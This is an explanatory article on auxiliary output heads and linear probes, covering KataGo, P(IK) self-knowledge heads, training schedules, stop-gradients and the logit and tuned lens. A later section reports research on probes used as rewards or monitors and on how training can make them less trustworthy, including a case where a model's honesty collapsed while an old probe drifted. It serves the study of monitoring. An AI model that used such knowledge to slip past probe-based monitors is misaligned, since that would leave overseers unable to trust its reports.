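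GoogLeNet's auxiliary classifiers used the same labels as the main output, so they gave the network no new information. A head can have a much larger effect when it predicts something that the network could ignore and still do well on the main loss. For example, *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) studies a world model, which predicts how a scene will change so that a planner can try out actions before taking them. An encoder turns each video frame into a vector, and a predictor estimates the next vector from recent ones and an action. In one test, a white ball bounces on its own while the planner steers a red ball to a target. The ordinary loss favours vectors that are varied and predictable, but doesn't require them to represent the red ball. With this loss alone, distances between vectors had a correlation of 0.42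 with differences in the white ball's position and −0.01 with differences in the red ball's, and only 1.1% of four-step plans succeeded.

Zhu and colleagues then added a small head that predicts an encoded version of the balls' positions and sizes, with k = 0.1. The correlation rose to 0.43 for the red ball but fell to 0.33 for the white ball, and 92.4% of plans succeeded. The ball task is close to a best case for this method because it exposes the fault that the head corrects. In four other environments, the success rate rose by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

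They kept the head shallow because, with a slightly deeper one, the encoder began to represent the positions poorly again. A deeper head can presumably recover the positions from a vector that encodes them less directly, which leaves the encoder with less to do. After training, a developer can remove the head without any loss, or keep it and use its predictions to penalise plans in which the balls would collide.

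### KataGo's map of the board

A head is more likely to be worth keeping if people want to know what it predicts. KataGo, an open-source program that learned Go by playing against itself, has such heads. In Go, two players place stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. At the end, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround. The second player also gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points, and the higher total wins.

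Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes KataGo, whose network has a trunk with two main heads, like AlphaZero's. A policy head predicts good moves, and a value head predicts who will win. The value head gets little training signal because each game produces only one win or loss. KataGo's main run recorded 241 million positions from 4.2 million games, so about 57 positions shared each result. Wu therefore had the network also predict the details that determine the result, namely who owns each point at the end of the game and by how much the winner is ahead. The program can compute these labels automatically from the final board.

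For ownership, the loss is

−(1.5/b²) · Σ o log ô

The sum runs over every point and both players. The label o is 1 if the player ends up owning the point, 0 if not and 0.5 if the players share it, ô is the prediction, and b is the width of the board. On a full-size board the weight is 1.5/361, or about 0.004. Because the loss adds up errors over 361 points, the average error per point has a weight of 1.5, the same as the error in predicting the winner. A value of k is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of the loss it multiplies.

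The final score has two losses, each with a weight of 0.02. One is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the exact score. The other compares cumulative probabilities:

Σ over x of [P(score < x) − P̂(score < x)]²

Suppose Black wins by 3.5 points, and two predictions both give that score a probability of 0.1. One puts the remaining 0.9 on a win by 4.5, the other on a win by 40.5. The first loss is 2.30 for both. The second loss is 0.81 for the closer prediction and about 30 for the other, because the cumulative probabilities differ by 0.9 at one value of x for the closer prediction and at 37 values for the other. The second loss therefore trains the network to put probability near the correct score, even when the exact score is hard to guess.

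According to Wu, the extra losses help by identifying where the network made a mistake. If KataGo loses a game because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't identify the corner. The ownership loss is large at the points in that corner and small elsewhere, so training corrects the network's judgment there. Wu suggests a rule of thumb: when the target is a sum or combination of smaller events, predicting those events is likely to help.

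To measure the benefit, Wu repeated a training run of about two days several times, leaving out one technique each time. The full version reached an Elo rating of 1329. Without the ownership and score targets it reached 1139, a gap at which the stronger side would win about three games in four. Reaching 1139 took about 1.65 times as much training without these targets as with them, the largest effect of the six techniques tested. Wu removed ownership and score together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. Another auxiliary output predicts the opponent's next move, with a loss weight of 0.15. KataGo never uses it to choose a move, but leaving it out reduced the rating to 1255.

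The ownership output can be drawn as a map of the board, with a prediction for every point. If the map assigns a black stone's point to White, the network predicts that Black will lose that stone. Areas where the prediction is close to even are still contested. The map lets a player see which part of the board accounts for a low chance of winning, which the value head's single number can't show. But it forecasts how the game would end if copies of KataGo played it out, and a game between weaker players may well end differently. It also doesn't explain KataGo's moves, which come from the policy and value heads and a search through possible continuations.

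### A head for what a model knows

Value and reward heads are probably the most common extra heads in language model training. A reward head replaces the next-token output with a single score for a whole response, and developers usually train it on pairs of responses that people have compared. A value head predicts, partway through a response, what reward the finished response will get. The training algorithm can then reinforce responses that turn out better than predicted. If the value head shares a trunk with the model that writes the responses, its loss enters the total loss with a weight k, as in KataGo. Some developers use a separate network for value prediction, so the value loss does not update that model.

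In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave a language model a head that predicts whether the model can answer a question. They call its output P(IK), the probability that "I know". The head computes this score at the last token of the question, before the model writes an answer.

For each training question, they sampled 30 answers from the model and checked them. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with the label "I don't know". The average loss over these copies is

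−[⅔ log p + ⅓ log(1 − p)]

This is lowest when p is ⅔, so the best prediction is the share of correct answers. They then fine-tuned the entire model and the head together on the head's loss. The labels describe the model before this training, so strictly speaking the head predicts what an earlier version could answer.

The label also isn't quite the same as knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans, an AI researcher, with a counterexample in which a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three quarters of the time.

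The table gives results for the largest model (52 billion parameters) after training on trivia questions alone and after training on four tasks: trivia, arithmetic, completing passages (LAMBADA) and writing Python functions. A question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were correct. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
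|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The head did well on trivia, and some of this performance carried over to other tasks. On GSM8K, broader training raised the AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752, though the added tasks included no word problems. Calibration carried over less well. After training on trivia, the head was better at ranking questions within arithmetic than within trivia, but its Brier score on arithmetic was worse. On LAMBADA, it gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5.

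P(IK) also rose when the prompt included helpful information, although the head's training questions came without any. For a question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. On GSM8K, good hints raised P(IK) more than misleading ones did, and hints for a different problem lowered it.

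### Self-knowledge or difficulty

A head could achieve these results without any information about its own model, by learning which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same architecture but were trained on different text. On the TriviaQA test set, only A answered 650 of the questions correctly, and only B answered another 826 correctly. A's head gave an average score of 0.463 to the questions only A got right and 0.408 to those only B got right. B's head gave 0.477 to the questions only B got right and 0.409 to those only A got right. General difficulty can't explain this, because it would shift both heads' scores in the same direction. But the differences are only 5 to 7 percentage points.

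These results might also arise because a head trained on A's record learns that A is bad at, say, questions about sport, which any other model could learn from the same record. So Kadavath and colleagues trained each model on both its own record and the other's. A model's own activations were an advantage in one of the two cases. For predicting what B knew, starting from B gave an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.846 when starting from A. For predicting what A knew, both starting points gave 0.863.

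More recent experiments have mostly found that a model has little or no advantage over other models in predicting its own correctness. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained language models to predict from a question alone whether a given model would answer correctly, using the probability of the word "yes" instead of a separate head. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama3-70B predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's with 78.2%. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have scored about the same.

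Their other results are more convincing. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models, and it predicted the correctness of Llama3.1-8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 when it was trained only on Llama3.1-8B's record. Both versions received the question and the answer. Much of what predicts a model's mistakes therefore seems common to many models.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge. Their models agreed (both right or both wrong) on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe on one model can predict another's success fairly well by detecting signs of its own model's success. They fitted linear probes to the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual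 questions, probes on a model's own activations now predicted its success better than probes on another model's. This advantage appeared from about layers 10 to 15 onwards, but in mathematics there was none at any depth.

The advantage on factual questions is small, about 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC on TriviaQA when averaged over layers. The reported figures also imply that the probes on a model's own activations scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, which is close to guessing. The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, since any sign of its own model's success now points to the wrong answer. This disadvantage can't fully explain the gap, because it produced no gap in mathematics. The result is stronger evidence that some self-knowledge exists than that it is useful in practice.

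Another way to control for question difficulty is to compare two answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) fitted probes to a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. The probes used activations from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, in cases where it had not yet stated an answer. They predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. A baseline based on question features did about as well across questions, but the probes retained some signal when comparing two attempts at the same question.

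Kadavath and colleagues had also considered asking the model to state its confidence in words, but saw no major gains in early experiments and chose the head. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, returned to this idea. They asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. Simple agreement between the two is misleading. Gemini 3 Flash reached 91%, but it was right 93% of the time and said "yes" 96% of the time, so it could hardly have done otherwise. Park and colleagues therefore used a measure from psychology:

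d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model said it knew the answer, and the false alarm rate is the corresponding share for wrongly answered questions. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that says it knows the answer equally often in both cases scores 0, regardless of how often it says so. Gemini scored 0.68, and a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, scored 0.29.

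They then made many slightly altered copies of the small model, scored each for correct answers and accurate self-reports, and moved the model's weights towards those of the better copies. After many rounds, the model's d′ was 1.02. The training also improved self-reports about made-up facts that the model had learned beforehand but had never practised self-reports on. This makes it less likely that the model only learned which trivia questions sound familiar.

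The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its behaviour better than explanations from a different family of models did. This evidence concerns behaviour more generally, and a model could well have useful information about how it makes decisions but little about whether its answers are true.

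### Joint or two-stage training

P(IK) was trained after the model's main training, while KataGo learned all of its outputs together. Developers often have to choose between these approaches, but comparisons of the two are hard to combine because "two-stage" can mean several things.

A developer can train the trunk, freeze it and then fit a head, which is essentially a probe. *Behavior-Grounded Lane Representation Learning for Multi-Task Traffic Digital Twins* (2026) compared this method with joint training for detecting unusual traffic. Accuracy levelled off near 81% with the frozen trunk but reached about 97% with joint training. The frozen trunk's activations apparently lacked some information relevant to the task, or encoded it in a form the head could not easily use.

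Dong and colleagues tried the reverse order. They first trained the image encoder with an auxiliary loss to predict the state of the scene, then dropped that loss and trained the encoder only to control the robot. They compared this with using both losses throughout and never using the auxiliary loss. The table gives the robots' success rates on 50 tasks for five pretrained encoders.

| Encoder | No auxiliary loss | Two-stage | Joint |
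|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 68.3% | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| MoCo v3 | 67.1% | 71.9% | 74.3% |
| MAE | 64.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| CLIP | 76.5% | 78.8% | 80.1% |
| DINOv2 | 76.7% | 78.4% | 79.5% |

Joint training always gave better results, but two-stage training, which drops the auxiliary loss after the first stage, still gave more than half of the improvement for four of the five encoders. Keeping the loss probably helps because later training without it can undo some of what the encoder learned in the first stage.

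Joint training isn't always better. *IPFormer* (2025), a network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from images, did best with two heads and two training stages. Keeping the first stage's loss during the second stage made the results worse at every loss weight tried. Freezing the network weights from the first stage also made them worse, as in the traffic study. So the trunk needed further training in the second stage, but the first stage's loss seems to have interfered with it.

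Sometimes joint and separate training give about the same accuracy, and the better choice is the one that needs less computation. *LOCUS* (2026) trains a vision-language model to draw a box around an object and to check proposed boxes, giving both losses equal weight. The joint model was as accurate as two separately trained models, and it processes each image only once for both tasks.

Joint training should not affect accuracy when two heads share no trainable weights. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) confirms this, reporting almost identical accuracy for joint and separate training. However, one head took about 95 passes through the data when trained jointly and only 50 when trained alone, because joint training continued until the combined loss stopped improving.

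## How probes and auxiliary heads are related

After training, a linear probe and an auxiliary head for sports bats can do the same calculation on the same layer with the same weights. You can't tell from that calculation whether the readout's errors were used to help train the trunk.

### One formula for both

Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss, and training moves the trunk's weights against it. One formula covers both kinds of readout:

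trunk gradient = ∇L_main + g · k · ∇L_aux

Here ∇ is the gradient, k is the weight of the auxiliary loss, as before, and g is the share of the readout's error that reaches the trunk. The readout is a probe when g = 0 and an auxiliary head when g = 1. With a probe, the trunk learns exactly what it would have learned without the readout. In both cases, the readout's error trains its own weights. If someone fits the probe after training, the trunk's weights don't change, so the first term disappears as well.

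A stop-gradient sets g to 0 while the trunk is still training. It passes the activation to the readout unchanged but treats it as a constant during backpropagation, so no gradient from the readout's loss reaches the trunk. Alain and Bengio recommend either using TensorFlow's stop-gradient function or managing the probe's weights separately from the network's. They also suggest marking such connections in diagrams with the symbol for a diode, an electrical part that lets current through in only one direction.

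The formula also allows values of g other than 0 and 1. Alain and Bengio wondered what would happen if someone trained a network to make certain layers less useful to linear classifiers, which amounts to a negative g. Most of the designs below set g between 0 and 1, or switch between those two values partway through training.

### One step on an activation

Recall that the slope of the logistic loss with respect to the raw score s is p − y. Since s = w · h + b, changing h changes s in proportion to w, and changing w changes s in proportion to h. The chain rule therefore gives

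gradient on the readout's weights = (p − y)h

gradient on the activation = (p − y)w

Fitting a probe uses only the first of these. Training a head uses both, and the second is what travels back into the trunk.

Suppose the activation h = (1, 0) comes from a sentence about a sports bat, so y = 1. With w = (1, 2) and b = 0, the raw score is 1 and p is 0.73, so p − y is −0.27. The gradient on the activation is (−0.27, −0.54). The table shows a step of size 0.5 against each gradient, with b held fixed.

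| | w | h | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 0.73 |
| Step on the weights only | (1.13, 2) | (1, 0) | 0.76 |
| Step on the activation only | (1, 2) | (1.13, 0.27) | 0.84 |

The second number in the activation started at zero and contributed nothing to the score. The step on the activation raised it to 0.27, and it now contributes 0.54 of the raw score of 1.67. It moved more than the first number only because w has a larger weight there. A probe measures what the network already makes readable, whereas training a head partly creates what the head reads. If a probe for sports bats is accurate, the network made that distinction readable without being trained to. An accurate head shows that the network could learn to make the distinction readable alongside its main task. This is a weaker finding about how the network works, but it is often more useful to a developer.

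Real training can't step on an activation directly. It changes the trunk's weights, and those changes also move the activations of other inputs. In the simplest trunk, a single matrix B with h = Bx, one step of size 0.5 on B moves the activation of another input x′ by

0.5 · (y − p) · (x · x′) · w

If x has length 1, its activation moves exactly as in the table. The activation for a similar input moves almost as far in the same direction, and the activation for an input at right angles to x doesn't move. So a head can change the activations for the kind of data it trains on and leave the rest unchanged, which can cause problems.

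### Probes on a network that has a head

Alain and Bengio attached probes to Inception v3, which trains with an auxiliary head, at four points during about two weeks of training. They wanted to know whether this head was "leading training", meaning that it classified images better than the main output early on.

The auxiliary branch's lead was small, and Alain and Bengio warned that it might not last until the end of training. A small lead would be expected if the branch's errors shape the layers beneath it, but the branch may simply learn faster because it has fewer layers between it and the input. Separating these explanations would require a second network without the branch, or with a stop-gradient in front of it. The comparison between layers is also rough, because each probe read 1,000 numbers, which made up a quarter of the activation at one layer and less than half a percent at another.

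### The last layer as a linear classifier

The network's ordinary output belongs to the same family. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, write the final layer of a language model as one weight vector w_v for every token v in the vocabulary. The probability of a token is

p(v) = exp(w_v · h) / Σ exp(w_u · h)

where the sum runs over all tokens u. If there were only two tokens, "bat" and "ball", dividing top and bottom by the first term would give

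p(bat) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w_bat − w_ball) · h))

This is a logistic probe with weights w_bat − w_ball and no constant. The gradient on the activation has the same form as before, now summed over the vocabulary as Σ (p_v − y_v)w_v. A gradient descent step moves the activation towards the correct token's vector and away from each other token's vector in proportion to that token's probability. In ordinary pretraining this is the only error the trunk receives, so the main output is a linear readout that the whole trunk has been trained to support.

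With a large vocabulary, part of that error never reaches the trunk. The smallest models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* have activations of 576 numbers and a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens. The error has one entry per token, so reducing it to 576 numbers discards part of it. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, calls this a gradient bottleneck and reports that the output layer lost over 99% of the gradient's size. The bat readout avoids this because its error is a single number. The value of g describes whether the trunk receives the readout's error, but how much of it arrives also depends on the readout's shape.

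### Blocking the gradient

Godey and Artzi tested what the gradient contributes by training the same head with and without a stop-gradient. The head predicts the next token by pointing to an earlier position in the text and copying the token there. It isn't strictly an auxiliary head, since its prediction is mixed into the main output and it has no loss of its own. But the test isolates the gradient's effect well because the two training runs differ only in the stop-gradient.

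A model with 135 million parameters reached a loss of 2.794 without the copying head and 2.763 with it. Adding a stop-gradient in front of the head, so that training did not shape the activations for it, raised the loss to 2.786 and left only about a quarter of the improvement. The model with the stop-gradient also used the head much less, giving copying an average probability of 0.05 instead of 0.21. Early in training, its loss was 0.029 lower than that of the model without the head, nearly the same lead as the full version had at the end, but most of that lead disappeared.

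Each version had only one run, although the remaining gain of 0.008 is still several times larger than the usual variation between runs. A second experiment supports the explanation. Godey and Artzi trained models on single bytes, with a vocabulary of 257, so that the output layer no longer discarded any of the error. The copying head did not improve these models, even though they used it as often as before.

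The effect is much larger when heads are attached to early layers. *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) studies image classifiers with heads at several depths, which let the network save computation by stopping early on easy images. It compares training only the heads on a frozen trunk, training the trunk and heads together from the start, and a mixed method that trains the trunk alone first and then everything together. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for one of the larger networks at different computation budgets, each given as an average share of the full computation.

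| Training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on a frozen trunk | 10.2% | 33.9% | 68.0% | 78.4% |
| Joint from the start | 50.1% | 74.0% | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Trunk first, then joint | 49.5% | 75.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% |

Letting the heads' training change the trunk raised accuracy from 10% to 50% at a quarter of the full computation. The early layers were nearly useless for recognising categories in the frozen trunk but useful in the jointly trained network, so a finding about one network may not hold for the other. Joint training lowered accuracy at full computation by 2 percentage points, but the mixed method avoided almost all of that loss. Kubaty and colleagues found that the middle heads influenced the trunk most in joint training, while the final head influenced it most in the mixed method, which probably explains the difference.

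*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds linear heads to a language model during training so that chosen content stays readable from selected activations. In one configuration, a new probe could then read that content with an AUROC of 1.000, but next-token loss was 0.047 higher. The accuracy figures all come from separately fitted probes rather than the heads, because a head and a trunk that learn together may adapt to each other in ways that other readouts can't use. This precaution seems sensible for any claim that an auxiliary loss has made a network more readable in general.

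### Between a probe and a head

A developer who wants some of the accuracy of a head without retraining the whole network can train a probe together with small adapters. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built readouts that flag made-up names, dates and citations while a language model is writing. They got the labels from a language model with web search. Their basic version is a logistic probe on a layer near the end of the network. The other version adds low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices, to all the layers before the probe and trains them together with it. The original weights stay fixed, but training the adapters to reduce the readout's error can change the activations.

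The table compares the two for Llama-3.3-70B. The last two columns give the share of positives found at a false positive rate of 10%.

| Test set | AUROC, linear | AUROC, adapters | Found, linear | Found, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.867 | 0.905 | 65% | 72% |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.873 | 0.906 | 65% | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.948 | 0.983 | 86% | 95% |
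| MATH (wrong solutions) | 0.864 | 0.875 | 69% | 65% |

The adapters clearly improved results on the first three sets. On mathematics, which neither readout had been trained on, they raised the AUROC slightly but lowered the share of wrong solutions found. In both cases, the linear probe achieved most of the available accuracy using the unchanged model.

Obeso and colleagues call both versions probes. By the definitions used here, the one with adapters is an auxiliary head, because its error changes the activations, and those changes carry through to the text the model writes. To limit this, they combine two losses:

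L = (1 − λ) · L_probe + λ · L_reg

L_reg can penalise the KL divergence of the model's next-token probabilities from the original ones, which is 0 if they haven't changed. With λ = 0.5, the divergence on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.0046 and the AUROC on LongFact was 0.890, compared with 0.854 for the linear probe. An LLM judge preferred the altered model's answers to the original's 52.8% of the time, so there was no sign that answers got worse. Raising λ keeps the model's behaviour closer to the original but slightly lowers accuracy, so it is roughly comparable to lowering g.

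With little or no such penalty, some of the models began to admit uncertainty more often in their answers, though Obeso and colleagues describe this as anecdotal. The probe's loss only trained the models to make hallucinations detectable, so the change in their answers is a good example of a readout shaping its trunk.

**Probing before fine-tuning.** Another option is to change g over time. Fine-tuning usually means attaching a new head with random weights to a pretrained network and training both on the new task. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares this with linear probing and with a two-step method that fits a linear probe first, then fine-tunes the whole network starting from that probe. It tests each method on data like the training data and on shifted data, such as satellite images of Africa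 and Europe after training on images of North America.

| Method | Similar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning did better than probing on similar data and much worse on shifted data. The gradient (p − y)w suggests why. At the start w is random, so the first steps push activations in a direction that has nothing to do with the task. Only some activations move. Kumar and colleagues proved for a simplified linear network that fine-tuning changes activations along directions found in the training data and leaves activations at right angles to those directions unchanged, as in the formula for x′ above. The head is then trained on the moved activations and makes errors on the others.

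If a probe supplies the initial w, the head is already nearly right, so p − y is small for most examples and training changes the trunk little. On one dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning alone moved the activations of familiar images by 0.019 on average, while probing first and then fine-tuning moved them by 0.001. The advantage of probing over fine-tuning depends on good pretrained activations and a large shift between training and test data. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set built to closely resemble the training data, fine-tuning alone reached 92.3% accuracy and the linear probe 82.7%.

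**Random and delayed blocking.** *Improving Tail-Augmented Speculative Drafting with Hidden State Mixing and Gradient Detach* (Galron, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, 2026) studies modules that predict several tokens ahead. The module drafts a few tokens with little compute and the full model checks them in one pass, which speeds up text generation. One of the paper's two methods randomly blocks gradients from flowing back to earlier activations and token vectors. Blocking a gradient with probability q scales it, on average, by g = 1 − q on that path. This method gave the best acceptance rates for the first few drafted tokens.

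Galron and colleagues also took models that had been trained with such a module, froze the trunk and continued training the module alone, in effect changing g from 1 to 0. Across five models, this lengthened the accepted drafts by up to 52%. Part of the improvement comes from their other new method, which they used in this extra stage, so it isn't all due to freezing the trunk. But the result shows that a head can still learn a lot from a trunk that no longer adapts to it.

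**Isolated heads.** Some recent designs keep g at 0 throughout, even though the readout is a working part of the system. Dilip, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Language Flow*, attach small multi-layer networks to a diffusion language model, which writes by gradually removing noise from a whole passage at once. The heads make the same prediction as the main output but do it worse, and the system exaggerates the difference:

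guided output = main + (λ − 1)(main − head)

For one model, this improved a standard measure of fluency from 38 to 23, where lower is better, and the text stayed equally varied. Dilip and colleagues use the stop-gradient to avoid having to balance several losses and to keep a deliberately weak head from damaging the trunk. Heads on early layers worked best, probably because a head near the end would almost repeat the main output, leaving little difference to exaggerate.

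Isolation also allows fair comparisons between readouts. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing*, trained many readouts on one frozen image network, each with its own optimiser, so that none could affect the trunk or another readout. A readout that averages the activations of all parts of an image reached 58% accuracy on ImageNet, while one that learned the order in which to read the parts reached 70%. The activations were identical, so even with g = 0 a score depends on the readout as well as the trunk.

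In the most extreme case, auxiliary heads replace the main loss for most of the trunk. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) splits the trunk into blocks and puts stop-gradients between them. ∇L_main is therefore zero in every block except the last, and each of these earlier blocks learns only from its own auxiliary head.

A single number can't describe every design, though. In *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026), the output layer and the trunk learn from different errors. The output layer's weights learn from the actual next tokens, while the trunk receives a gradient that pulls the predictions made further ahead towards the model's ordinary ones.

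### Byrnes on feedback

In a February 2026 discussion, Steven Byrnes wrote that there is no sharp line between a network with a numerical readout wrapped around it and a network with an auxiliary output head, and called them two ways of thinking about the same thing. This is right about the finished calculation, and the intermediate designs show that training methods also form a continuum. But the two don't provide the same evidence, since Kubaty and colleagues found very different results at the two ends of that continuum.

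Byrnes made the remark while defending a larger argument about reinforcement learning, in which a reward determines which behaviour a system repeats. If a probe of the system's own activations helps to set the reward, training can make the probe less trustworthy. Byrnes agrees with critics who warn against this for language models, but he thinks the human brain does something similar without the most direct form of the problem. People can feel distress merely because they believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward must depend on a reading of its beliefs.

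His explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them in different ways. In his simplified picture, desires are a learned linear function of beliefs, rather like a probe, that scores each thought or plan as good or bad. The reward changes this function but not the beliefs. On this view, the deciding factor is whether the score feeds back into the part being read. A language model doesn't separate beliefs from desires in this way, because the same weights serve both purposes.

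On 13 February 2026 Byrnes added a correction saying that his account was oversimplified. The reward doesn't rewrite the beliefs directly, but it affects which existing plans the system repeats, and so indirectly affects what the readout receives. He still considers the separated design much less obviously doomed than the usual one, but he doesn't claim that it would be safe.

*Features as Rewards* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, comes closest to testing Byrnes's argument. It used a probe's score as a reward to reduce hallucinations. The probe read a frozen copy of the original model, so training could not change the activations used to compute the reward. Hallucinations fell by 58%, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of using a capable LLM judge. After training, the probe was equally accurate on the original and trained models' activations, so Goodfire could keep using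 it as a monitor. This fits Byrnes's argument, but the probe may have stayed accurate because the trained model had changed very little overall. The paper also did not include a comparison with a probe that read the model being trained.

Other evidence suggests that a lack of feedback isn't enough to keep a probe accurate. *RST* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. Suppose a probe with w = (1, 0) reads the first number of an activation, and later training rotates the activations so that the same information ends up in the second number. A new probe with w = (0, 1) would work perfectly, but the old one would no longer read anything relevant. This can happen without the trunk receiving any information about the old probe, since any further training could rotate the activations.

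*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found a milder version in practice. It fitted a probe for whether the answer to a problem can be derived, where a positive score means that it can, and then trained the model on a reward that did not involve the probe. In ten runs where the model's honesty collapsed, the old probe still ranked problems well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But problems without a derivable answer now averaged +2 to +13, so the original threshold classified the typical one as derivable. Problems with a derivable answer averaged +22 to +27, so a higher threshold would have separated most of the problems correctly again.

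Feedback can sometimes help. An auxiliary head feeds back into the activations it reads, and in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* this made the chosen content more readable, even to new probes. The head's error in that paper was p − y, where the label y came from outside the network. A reward computed from p alone uses no label. So it matters what the score is compared with, as well as where it goes, which is Byrnes's question. The trunk can also drift without any feedback, so a developer who keeps an old probe after further training needs newly labelled examples to check whether it still works.

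## Readouts that produce words

Every probe and auxiliary head described so far predicts something chosen in advance and outputs numbers. But a language model already has one readout that produces words, the final linear layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) reported the results of applying this layer to activations from earlier in the network.

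### The logit lens

A logit is a raw score before the network converts it into a probability. GPT-2, the model in this experiment, has 48 layers, activations of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If h is the activation after one of the layers, the model's final scores are

final scores = W · norm(h + everything later layers add)

W contains one weight vector per token, and norm centres the activation and rescales it to a standard size. The logit lens leaves out the later additions:

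logit lens scores = W · norm(h)

The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped its remaining layers. The table shows two examples from a passage about GPT-3.

| Text so far | Top token at an earlier layer | Top token at the last layer | Actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We train GPT-3, an aut" | "oreceptor" | "oregressive" | "oregressive" |
| "model with 175" | "million" | "," | "billion" |

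The earlier guesses are wrong but sensible. "Autoreceptor", for example, is a real word from neuroscience. Very early layers often produce nonsense, but by the middle layers the model's final choice usually ranks near the top. One exception was a sentence that repeated an earlier phrase ending in "plasma". The model correctly predicted "plasma" again, but the word ranked low until the last few layers. The network must have carried the word forward in a form the lens could not decode.

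The lens can only work if earlier layers use the same coordinates as the last one. Suppose the weight vectors are (1, 0) for "bat" and (0, 1) for "ball". At the last layer, the activation (2, 1) favours "bat". If an earlier layer stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, its activation is (1, 2), and the lens returns "ball". The earlier activation contains the same information, but W is matched to the last layer's order. Transformers have some tendency to keep the same coordinates across layers, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, but this isn't guaranteed.

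Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens works badly on several models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured some tokens over others. In most layers, its average probabilities differed from the model's final ones by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

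### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected this by adding a translation step for each layer:

tuned lens scores = W · norm(Ah + b)

The matrix A converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. In the example above, it would swap the two numbers. The vector b represents what the later layers add on average. Fitting starts with A as the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged. It then adjusts A and b, but not the model's weights, to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction.

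Both lenses are linear readouts of a normalised activation. To choose between "bat" and "ball", they compute

logit lens: (w_bat − w_ball) · norm(h)

tuned lens: (w_bat − w_ball) · norm(Ah + b)

The logit lens uses only the model's own weights, so it requires no fitting. The tuned lens also uses the model's W, but it requires fitting A and b, with the model's own output as the label. If the model is about to predict "ball" by mistake, "ball" is still the correct reading. The tuned lens therefore estimates the model's final prediction, and its accuracy is no evidence about whether the model is factually correct.

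Reusing W also leaves fewer parameters to fit. For GPT-2, A has 2.6 million entries, while a new output layer would have 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that new output layers took longer to train and often ended up worse.

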